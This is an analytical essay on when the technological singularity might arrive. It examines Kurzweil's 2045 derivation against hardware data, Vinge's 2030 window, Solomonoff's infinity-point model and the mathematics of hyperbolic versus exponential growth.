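# When the technological singularity is expected: Kurzweil's 2045, earlier dates, and why forecasters disagree

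## What a singularity date refers to, and how a growth curve produces one

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast or too deep for unaided people to follow. Most people who expect it think artificial intelligence will cause it, though some also think it could come from brain implants, computer networks or biologically enhanced humans. The debate over its timing centres on two dates. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, has predicted since 2005 that it will happen in 2045. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived after 2030.

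Those dates refer to different events, partly because "singularity" has several meanings. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine in the literature and found that many writers, including Vinge, mix several of them. When dating the singularity, it helps to distinguish three: a feedback process in which machines improve machines, a horizon past which people cannot predict, and a point where a mathematical function becomes infinite.

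### Feedback, horizon, infinity

The feedback idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out Good's implicit assumption that this step repeats, with each AI building a successor that is better at AI research than itself.

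It is hard to say when a process like this begins. AI systems already write code for their successors and have found faster ways to multiply matrices, so in a weak sense the loop is running now, with people doing much of the work. A forecaster could instead date the explosion from the day machines do all of the research, or from the day progress passes some stated speed. The date also depends on which loop the forecaster means. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates an explosion that runs on software improvements alone from one that also needs better chip technology, and from a "full-stack" version that needs automated chip production as well. Training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory, so the software loop has the shortest delays and would probably be the first that AI takes over. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* describes a "soft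 takeoff" as a transition that lasts years, whose beginning and end people might still dispute.

Vinge used the word to describe a limit on prediction. In a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he expected the creation of intelligences greater than ours to bring a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) calls it a point where "our old models must be discarded". Vinge knew that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken decades earlier of an approaching "essential singularity" in human affairs, in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam recorded. But von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress accelerating, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity and wrote that without it there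 would only be a glut of technical riches.

A horizon is hard to date because its location depends on the observer. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" while the singularity was still decades away. He instead dated its cause, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, also compares the singularity to a black hole, but he thinks people can reason about what lies beyond the horizon, much as physicists reason about the inside of a black hole. For him, the singularity comes when technical progress is so fast that "unenhanced" human intelligence cannot follow it, and he calls the earlier arrival of machines that match human intelligence "just the precursor".

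Some modellers take their definition from mathematics, where a singularity can be a point at which a function grows without limit. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses this definition because it is less ambiguous than the alternatives. The date is calculated from an equation, so two people with the same equation and the same data will get the same year. They may still disagree about what happens in that year, because that depends on which quantity the equation describes.

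In Ord's example, an engineer measures an AI system by the average time it runs between mistakes. If the system becomes perfectly reliable, that number goes to infinity, while the share of correct answers only reaches 100 per cent. The system may still be worse than a person at many things the engineer never tested. Some changes of scale, however, don't affect whether or when a quantity becomes infinite. Taking the logarithm turns an exponential curve into a straight line, but if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm does too, at the same date.

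The meanings can also conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted singularity talk into three schools (accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion) and argued that their milder claims are compatible but their strong claims mostly contradict each other. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the transistors on a chip, to 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, the event horizon school denies that anyone can forecast the rest, and the intelligence explosion school expects progress to far outpace the old curve. A smooth trend is therefore more reliable for predicting when greater-than-human intelligence will arrive than for predicting what happens afterwards.

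### Milestones and probabilities

Many forecasts that enter this debate do not mention a singularity at all. They date something that might come before it or cause it.

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, though forecasts use quite different tests for "most". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, which is close to what Good meant by an ultraintelligent machine. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. This last definition depends only on effects, so a system with large gaps in its abilities could meet it, while a system that matched people at everything might not meet it for some years if few firms used it.

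Forecasters usually give probabilities. A median date is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50 per cent chance of having happened. Somebody whose median for human-level AI is 2060 thinks it is as likely to arrive by then as later or never. When a forecaster leaves some chance of very long delays, the single most likely year often falls well before the median.

An interval gives the spread, such as the years between which the forecaster places 90 per cent of the probability. It covers only the sources of uncertainty the forecaster included. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, simulated 10,000 continuations of world economic output from 2019 and drew bands around the median path. The bands reflect the randomness of history and the imprecision of his estimates. They leave out, as he notes, uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure, which may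 well be larger for a forecast of this kind. Vinge's window is looser still, because he said he would be surprised by a date outside it but gave no probability.

A conditional forecast applies only if something else is true. The condition may be that present trends continue or that governments do not intervene, but the one that causes the most confusion is that the event happens at all. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 70 per cent chance of arriving this century and a median date of 2060 if it does. The chance of superintelligence by 2060 is then half of 70 per cent, or 35 per cent, and the unconditional median is later. A forecaster who thought superintelligence only 40 per cent likely ever to arrive could still report a conditional median of 2060, but would have no unconditional median. Comparing a conditional median with an unconditional one therefore makes the forecaster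 who gave the conditional median look more confident than they are.

### Two laws of growth

Some forecasters reach a date by judgement. Others extend a curve, and here the type of curve makes an enormous difference.

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. If y is the quantity and g its growth rate, then

dy/dt = g·y

where dy/dt is the speed at which y increases. At 3 per cent a year y doubles about every 23 years, and it goes on doubling every 23 years for as long as the law holds. It gets very large. It never becomes infinite, and no year on the curve is special.

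To get a date from an exponential, a forecaster has to take a threshold from outside the curve, such as the level of computing power at which the singularity is supposed to arrive. The time y takes to grow K-fold is ln(K)/g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes 230 years and a ten-thousandfold increase takes 307, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal. If y doubles every year, a thousandfold increase takes only ten years and another factor of ten adds a little over three. A forecaster can then misjudge the threshold badly and still be within a decade or so of the right year, provided that crossing the threshold brings about the event, which the formula cannot show.

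Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that rises with the quantity itself:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b), with b greater than zero

Here a is a constant, and the growth rate is a·y^b. The law is a natural candidate wherever the thing that grows also contributes to its own growth, as with AI software that carries out AI research. Ord writes the exponent as r, which is 1 + b here.

This curve does become infinite, and at a definite date. To find it, Ord adds up the time that each small step of the climb takes. A gain of size dy takes dy divided by the current speed, a·y^(1+b). As y rises the steps take less and less time, and the sum of all of them, from today's level y₀ up to infinity, is a finite number: 1/(b·a·y₀^b). Since a·y₀^b is just the present growth rate g, the wait is

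T = 1/(b·g) years

The wait depends only on b and the current growth rate of y, not on y's present size. If output grows at 3 per cent a year and b is 1, the wait is 1/(1 × 0.03), or about 33 years. If b is 0.5, it is about 67 years.

With b = 1, each time y doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 16.7 years, then 8.3, then 4.2, and so on, for a finite total of 33.3 years. Ord describes a toy model with the same pattern that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, built in 1985. Once AI does the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed also makes the AI work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

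For other values of b the doublings shorten by other amounts. At a present growth rate of 3 per cent the formulas give:

| b | First doubling | Each later doubling, relative to the one before | Wait until y is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exponential) | 23.1 years | same length | never |
| 0.1 | 22.3 years | 0.93 times as long | 333 years |
| 0.5 | 19.5 years | 0.71 times as long | 67 years |
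| 1 | 16.7 years | half as long | 33 years |
| 2 | 12.5 years | a quarter as long | 17 years |

Johansen and Sornette (2001) emphasise in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that any b above zero produces an infinity, however small it is. But halving b doubles the wait. A forecaster who revised b from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the infinity back by 17 years, even though the first doubling would come only about eight months later. Because two curves can look almost the same for twenty years and still reach infinity at very different dates, forecasters have to estimate b from long runs of data, which tend to be rough. When Johansen and Sornette fitted the law directly to population and financial figures, many different solutions fitted almost equally well. The wait is also inversely proportional to the growth rate, which is usually easier to measure. With b = 1, lowering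 the growth rate from 3 per cent to 2 lengthens the wait from 33 years to 50.

Some faster-than-exponential curves are not hyperbolic. If dy/dt is proportional to y multiplied by its own logarithm, the growth rate keeps rising forever, but y stays finite at every date. Ord thinks such a law is plausible if, for example, y counts AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their total number. He also points out that Kurzweil preferred this form to the hyperbolic one because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Kurzweil's 2045 is therefore the date when growth passes a threshold he chose, not the date when a formula becomes infinite.

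Sandberg lists infinite progress among his nine meanings of "singularity" but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations" that signal a change of regime, and Ord expects something the model leaves out to take over before the blow-up date. On this view, if growth has followed the hyperbolic law so far, it must stop doing so before that date. The equation alone is not enough to tell how long before, or whether growth will then level off, fall or follow another law.

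## Kurzweil's case for 2045

Kurzweil reaches 2045 by extending a trend in the price of computing until machines exceed human brains by a margin he considers decisive. The trend has to continue for forty years from his 2005 book, longer than he expected any existing chip technology to keep improving. He therefore relies on what he calls the law of accelerating returns to argue that new technologies will keep arriving.

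### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a claim about evolution in general, with technology as its latest stage. Each stage produces better methods, which help create the next stage. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper, then used computers to design their successors. Kurzweil thinks innovators improve a capability by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, so it grows exponentially. He adds that as computing gets cheaper, people spend more on improving it, which raises the growth rate itself. His main evidence is the price-performance of computing, which is the amount of computation a fixed sum buys. By his account, it took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle and about one year by the early 2000s.

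Kurzweil accepts that any particular technology eventually reaches a limit. Each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. As it nears its limit, researchers put more effort into a replacement, which is usually already used in some niche. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. By about 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios, and they then replaced tubes in computers. Kurzweil counts five such technologies (electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits) and expects three-dimensional molecular computing to be the sixth.

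In this form, the law could still hold after Moore's law ends, because Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. A long plateau between technologies would be evidence against it. Five technologies in a century are a small sample, though, and wanting a replacement doesn't guarantee that one exists.

Using the law also does not require knowing which design will succeed. Kurzweil compares technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour physicists can predict from the laws of thermodynamics without being able to predict the path of any one molecule.

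He applies the law well beyond computing. He thinks the overall rate of innovation doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The total is 20,000 if each decade runs at the speed reached at its end, but nearer 15,000 if the speed rises smoothly. For evidence, *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book, combines fifteen lists of key events in biological and technological history, in which the gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present. The agreement among the lists is weak evidence, since everyone who compiles one knows the recent past best and is likely to divide it more finely. The 2045 date does not depend on the lists, because Kurzweil derives it from the price of computing alone.

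### Deriving the date

Kurzweil first estimates how much computation a machine would need to do what a brain does. He scales up from parts of the brain whose function researchers have reproduced. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina detects edges and motion ten million times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the part of the retina that does this, so it would need roughly 10^14 instructions per second. Scaling up from a simulation of hearing also gives about 10^14, and from one of the cerebellum, 10^15. Kurzweil uses 10^16 calculations per second (cps) to be conservative. He estimates that simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10^19 cps, but thinks that this much might be needed only to copy a particular person's mind.

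The rest follows in five steps, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs with page references:

1. Ten billion people at 10^16 cps each make 10^26 cps for all living human brains.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 cps.
3. The world will spend about $10^12 a year on computation by 2030, up from $10^11 in 2005. That is a billion purchases of $1,000.
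4. A billion times 10^17 is 10^26, so the machines built in one year will equal all human brains.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps. The same yearly spending then buys 10^35 cps, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The multiplication is right, but it requires a much faster pace than the one doubling a year that Kurzweil usually gives. $1,000 has to buy a billion times more computation in the mid-2040s than in the early 2030s. That takes 30 doublings, so if the rise starts in 2032 and ends in 2045, each doubling takes about five months. At one doubling a year, the rise would end in 2062. In a 2006 interview with the computing magazine ACM Ubiquity, Kurzweil allowed 25 years for the billionfold rise, which would give 2057.

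Most of this gap disappears if the doubling time keeps shrinking, as Kurzweil claims. By his figures, it fell from two years to one over roughly half a century. If it continues to halve every fifty years, starting from one year in 2005, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps in about 2050. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he also expects $1,000 of computing to exceed the power of all human brains by 2050. The accelerating trend therefore probably puts the threshold around 2050, whereas a constant one-year doubling time puts it in 2062.

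Kurzweil also gives a range for the early 2030s. He thinks $1,000 would probably buy about 10^20 cps, instead of 10^17, with chips specialised for repetitive tasks and idle computers borrowed over the internet. Reaching 10^26 from there takes 20 doublings of about eight months each. But the same methods should still be available in the 2040s and would raise the later figure too, so the higher starting point helps his case less than it seems to. Starting from 10^20 is valid only if his 10^26 already includes these methods, and he does not specify whether it does.

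Kurzweil's figures for 2030 don't quite agree with each other either. He expects $1,000 of computing to match about a thousand brains that year, or 10^19 cps, which is a hundred times the figure he uses to date the singularity. Perhaps he chose a cautious number for the derivation. Yearly doubling from 10^19 cps in 2030 reaches 10^26 in 2053.

### Why he passes over the early 2030s

On these numbers, the machines built in a single year of the early 2030s would match all human brains combined. Kurzweil expects them to be more useful than the same number of brains, because they will share skills instantly, have accurate memory and always run at full capacity. But he does not call this the singularity, because it "does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence".

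AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, sees no reason why a profound disruption should wait until machines lead by a factor of a billion. That number might mark a point by which something disruptive should already have happened, but this is a weaker claim than a date. The objection is right, and Kurzweil's definition strengthens it. He defines the singularity by the speed of progress but gives no way to derive that speed from a ratio of computing power. Elsewhere in the book, he describes the singularity as an expansion of human intelligence by a factor of trillions.

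The choice of threshold moves the date a good deal. Starting from parity in 2032 and holding yearly spending at $10^12, the dates are:

| Machine computing built per year, relative to all human brains | One doubling a year | One doubling every 5.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2032 | 2032 |
| A thousand times | 2042 | 2036 |
| A million times | 2052 | 2041 |
| A billion times | 2062 | 2045 |

AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil counts the hardware produced in a year, although his argument requires the total in use. The two are probably similar if computers last only a few years. A more serious gap in his argument is that a list of advantages machines have over people does not show that machines are better overall.

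### The 2029 prediction and the argument about software

Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough. He expects software to catch up and a computer to pass the Turing test in 2029, his second well-known date, and he has made a bet on it. In the test, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

In 2005 Kurzweil expected the software for human-level intelligence to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanning was doubling about every year, and researchers already had working models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. *The Six Epochs* predicts effective models of human intelligence in the mid-2020s and a machine that passes the Turing test by the end of that decade. Kurzweil expected hardware equal to one brain to be available for $1,000 about ten years before the end of the decade.

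Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this part of the case in an October 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument that human-level software needs a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. Allen thought all of these unlikely by 2045. He argued that duplicating a brain would still require understanding it, because a scan shows where the parts are, but a working model must also reproduce how they behave. He thought AI research was far from building an equivalent from scratch and showed no exponential improvement.

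This rests on what Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain's neural structure gets harder to understand as researchers learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation. Better instruments would then produce more data every year, but the remaining problem would grow too. Allen also thought that science advances irregularly. Nobody could have predicted from past trends when discoveries such as neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to rewire itself, would be made.

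Kurzweil replied the following week in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the 2005 book, which Kurzweil had written to answer exactly these criticisms. The book answers the charge of complexity mainly by pointing to the genome, whose information, about 800 million bytes or 30 to 100 million after compression, is far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Kurzweil infers that the genome must specify simple patterns, which the growing brain repeats with random variation. In the cerebellum, for example, one wiring pattern recurs billions of times. Someone who understands the pattern therefore does not need to catalogue each copy.

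This argument is a good reply to the claim that the brain's design is endlessly complicated, but a weaker one to the claim that the design is hard to discover, because short instructions can take a very long time to decipher. An adult brain also contains a great deal that it learned from experience and that is not in the genome.

The two men were also measuring different things. Kurzweil's exponential trends track scanning resolution and database size, and he assumes that understanding of the brain follows close behind, which Allen denies. AI Impacts judged that Allen had not given enough support to settle the matter, because slow progress towards a distant goal does not show that the goal is out of reach by a given year. Better measures of progress in neuroscience would help settle it.

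The dispute about the brain now matters less for the date. Researchers have since built language models that converse, write software and prove theorems, mostly by training large neural networks on text, with little help from detailed brain scans. Allen now looks too pessimistic about building intelligence from scratch. Kurzweil's expectation that the software would come from reverse-engineering the brain has not held up well either, though his date of 2029 may still be about right.

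### The hardware forecast against the record

In 2005 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2020. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, measures performance in bit-operations per second, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. In its data, Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, provides about 3.9 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar. For $1,000, that is about 2.4 × 10^13 calculations per second on 16-bit numbers.

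The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about 400. Counting 8-bit calculations would halve the gap, and adjusting for inflation since 2005 would change it by less than a factor of two. Epoch AI's prices cover only the chip or its module, so a complete computer would do somewhat worse.

Much of the error seems to come from what Kurzweil added to the basic trend. On that trend he had expected 10^16 cps only in 2025, but he brought the date forward by counting on specialised chips and borrowed computers. A personal computer in 2005 managed more than 10^9 cps, so reaching 2.4 × 10^13 by 2020 took at most 14 or 15 doublings in 15 years, while his forecast of 10^16 needed 23. Yearly doubling therefore roughly held, at least if a general-purpose processor can be compared with a later AI chip. AI chips are specialised hardware of the sort he counted on, so the measured figure already includes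 much of their benefit.

The later figures fit his forecast less well. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance rose by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. By the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 16-bit calculations per second, less than a hundredth of 10^16. Three years is a short window, and growth was uneven. Price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then rose at a rate of roughly one doubling a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. But Kurzweil's derivation requires doubling times well under a year by the 2030s, and these figures show no sign of them. If growth continued at 49 per cent a year, $1,000 would not buy 10^26 cps until the mid-2090s.

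Slower doubling also weakens his defence against errors in the brain estimate. Kurzweil calculated that if that estimate were a thousand times too low, the singularity would come only about eight years later. At 1.7 years per doubling, the delay would be 17 years.

Total production looks much better for Kurzweil than price-performance does. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2025 add up to about $196 billion spent on AI chips that can together perform about 1.6 × 10^22 16-bit calculations per second. That is roughly one six-thousandth of Kurzweil's 10^26 for all human brains, but three times the capacity of the chips sold in 2024. If sales kept tripling, they would reach 10^26 in about 2033, close to his date for parity. However, much of the growth came from higher spending, which would have to keep rising as fast as it did in 2025 and would reach about $8 trillion a year by 2033, eight times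 what he assumed. If a brain needs only 10^14 calculations per second, as the lower estimates suggest, parity requires far less money.

### His record as a forecaster

Kurzweil often cites his forecasting record to support his dates. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and counted 86 per cent as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, graded predictions from the same book and accepted far fewer of those for 2009 than Kurzweil had. They judged more than half of the predictions for 2019 to be false. Some of the difference comes from vague wording, which leaves graders to decide whether a prediction is true when a device exists but few people use it.

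Kurzweil's most accurate forecasts have been about raw computing power. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second around the end of the decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. His medical forecasts have been much less accurate. He expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s and to overcome most major diseases. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, cites his 2009 claim that by 2024 technology could rejuvenate him to a biological age of forty. In 2024 he predicted that by 2029 medical progress would give diligent people back a full year of life expectancy for every year they lived.

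Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast extended a measured trend by a few years, while his medical forecasts also assumed that faster information technology would soon solve problems in biology. His forecast of a singularity in 2045 needs both a long extrapolation and a similar assumption about what faster information technology will achieve, so his success with supercomputers gives it only limited support.

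### What changed in 2024

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He now describes the singularity mainly as a millionfold expansion of human intelligence, achieved by connecting people's brains to computers. His 2005 book already described microscopic robots linking brains to machines. In a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page that collects his recent statements, he expects people to merge with computers once they are small enough to fit in a blood cell.

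Kurzweil's million and billion measure different things. He expected the machines built in one year to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains together, whereas the million is how many times more powerful an enhanced person would be than an unenhanced one. By the 2005 estimate of the brain's computing power, a millionfold expansion takes 10^22 cps per person. For ten billion people, that is 10^32 cps, a thousandth of the yearly production he once expected for 2045.

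The new threshold is easier to reach, but still hard to reach by 2045 through cheaper hardware alone. If computation per dollar grows at Epoch AI's rate of 49 per cent a year, $1,000 would buy 10^22 cps in about 2072. If a brain needs only 10^14 cps, $1,000 would buy a millionfold expansion in about 2061. People could reach the threshold sooner if they spent more than $1,000 each or if software became more efficient. They would also need a brain interface with enough bandwidth, and chip prices can't be used to predict when one will exist.

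## Vinge and the argument for a singularity by 2030

Vinge's forecast concerns an earlier stage than Kurzweil's. Vinge predicted when the first intelligence greater than a human's would be created, and he expected the rest of the transition to follow within months or less because of feedback. His date for that first intelligence depends mainly on hardware.

### The 1993 forecast

Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network and its users might wake up as a single intelligence. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on improvements in hardware, which had followed a steady curve for decades. Vinge extended the curve and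 concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years.

The number of routes also made Vinge more confident. Four independent routes, each with a 30 per cent chance, would give a 76 per cent chance that at least one worked. But routes that need the same hardware will all be late if the hardware is late. In notes he wrote in 2003, published with the essay in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), Vinge added that the biological route also depends on computers, though indirectly.

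Vinge showed no calculation for his thirty-year estimate. The closest he came was describing a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 falls just inside that range.

Two minorities at the workshop disagreed. One thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, or ten doublings. The other suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion, or 33 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, the smaller gap closes by 2007 and the larger one in 2042, so the uncertainty about neurons was enough to move the date well past 2030.

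Vinge also thought that the software would take "lots of false starts", so self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware didn't match the brain until 2030, his window would leave no time to write the software. He also described another route, intelligence amplification, which uses computers to extend human minds. He thought this was very likely much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. A person with a PhD and a good workstation, he wrote, could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. That combination didn't lead to runaway progress in 1993, so amplification would have to go much further.

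Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. People can repeat a forecast of "thirty years from now" forever without being proved wrong. I. J. Good had also set an end date, writing in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

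Finally, he assumed that nobody would stop it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large military and economic advantage that a government which forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. This is a reason to doubt that governments could prevent the event permanently, but a weaker reason to expect it by 2030, because a ten-year slowdown could delay it past that date.

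### Why the rest would follow quickly

Vinge argued mainly by analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can test each change on living bodies. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds to differ from us as much as we differ from animals. They would also create still more intelligent machines, each in less time than the last. He expected a "Posthuman era" within a month or two of the first such machine, or perhaps a day or two.

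In a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity*, Vinge also cited the Slammer worm, a malicious program known for spreading quickly. The worm is evidence that finished software can spread quickly, but it is little evidence of how quickly a machine could do the research needed to improve itself.

In his 2003 notes, Vinge contrasts a "hard takeoff" of a few hundred hours with a "soft takeoff" that takes decades, perhaps more than a century. In a soft takeoff, greater-than-human intelligence could arrive in 2030 and the full transition might not end until after 2130.

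Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the speed claim on the Extropians mailing list. Robin Hanson, an economist, objected that human progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed. He added that processors had become far faster over the last century without much effect on economic growth. Hal Finney replied that computers might still do too little of the world's thinking for the effect to show. Hanson answered that even if total computing power drove growth, output might double about every two years. That would be more than ten times as fast as an economy growing at 3 per cent a year, but much slower than Vinge's day or two.

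Vinge responded by reducing his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and the progress that follows will be harder to understand than past advances. Neither claim includes a speed. Hanson concluded that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend his views about timing, which seems fair from their exchange.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

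Ray Solomonoff had already put the runaway into equations, in a fuller model than the simplified version Ord describes. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that machines as capable as a human computer scientist exist and that somebody buys more of them every year. He used two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is yearly spending, as a fraction of what it would cost at the starting price to add machines equal to the whole human community. The first equation means that money buys more machine scientists as computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when more scientists work on it. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that the human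 community alone would double x every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the square, c becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". If R is 0.1, this point comes about 11 years after the start. With ten times the spending it comes in less than five years, and with a tenth of the spending it comes in about 21 years.

To estimate the starting point, he guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. If prices halved every four years, they would fall about a thousandfold in forty years, and all 10,000 machines would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would put the infinity point in about 2036.

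His price forecast has held up reasonably well. It implies that enough computing power to match a human brain would cost $10,000 in 2025. At Epoch AI's prices for the end of that year, $10,000 bought about 9 × 10^14 calculations per second, which is between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the speed required.

The growth after 2025 is harder to believe. With R at 0.1, the machines match the human scientists after about five years. The whole community reaches ten times its original size shortly before the tenth year and a hundred times about one year later. The price of computing has to fall by a factor of a hundred during that year. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and that the critical assumption here was the continued fall in cost. He claimed only that growth by a factor of at least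 100 within the 11 years was very likely, but in his model even that requires computing to become almost 9,000 times cheaper.

In an afterthought to the paper, he wrote that his hardware cost might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. At his rate of improvement, that would delay the start by 6 to 13 years. But he thought fewer than 10,000 brain-equivalents might be enough, because the parts of one large machine would cooperate better than separate scientists do, so the two errors might cancel out.

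The 2036 date also covers only the hardware. Solomonoff thought the most critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he estimated was 1 to 50 years away, with 2 to 25 much more likely.

### The halving series and its premise

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a simpler version of the argument in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), with the same halving pattern as Ord's toy model. Computers as capable as people take over the research, and each doubling of speed still needs two years of their working time. The calendar time is then

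2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

To see why, call the total S. The terms after the first add up to half of S, so S = 2 + S/2, which gives S = 4. In the passage that Hanson quoted in 1998, Yudkowsky expected human-equivalent computers in about 2035 at the old rate of progress. Adding four years gives 2039, well after Vinge's window ends in 2030.

The sum depends on each doubling being no harder than the last. Suppose instead that each one takes k times as much work as the one before. The machines also work twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes k/2 times as long as the previous one. As long as k is below 2, the total is 4/(2 − k) years:

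| Work per doubling, relative to the one before (k) | Length of successive doublings, in years | Time until speed is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5 … | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 … | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.8 … | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 … | never |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5 … | never |

The conclusion can therefore be true even if the premise is false, as long as the work less than doubles each time. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* addresses the similar question of whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one.

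Hanson tested the premise against history. If all of humanity drives computer progress, the doubling time should have shortened proportionally as world population tripled since 1930, but it did not. If only hardware researchers drive it, progress should have sped up in proportion to their numbers, which had grown over the previous half-century, but it did not. No one would expect the doubling time to halve next year if the number of researchers doubled.

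These are good reasons to think that k is above 1, but they don't show that it is as high as 2. If the number of chip researchers doubled every ten years while chip speed doubled every two, each doubling of speed would take about 15 per cent more work than the last. That would make k 1.15, and the series of doublings would still reach infinite speed in 4.7 years.

Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, pointed out that engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason why the next step should be explosive and not merely exponential. If computing power is the input that matters, it doubled with every generation and the next doubling took just as long. In that case k is 2 and growth stays exponential. It is hard to tell from the historical record which of the two readings is right, because people did the essential thinking throughout. I think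 this is the main uncertainty in the argument.

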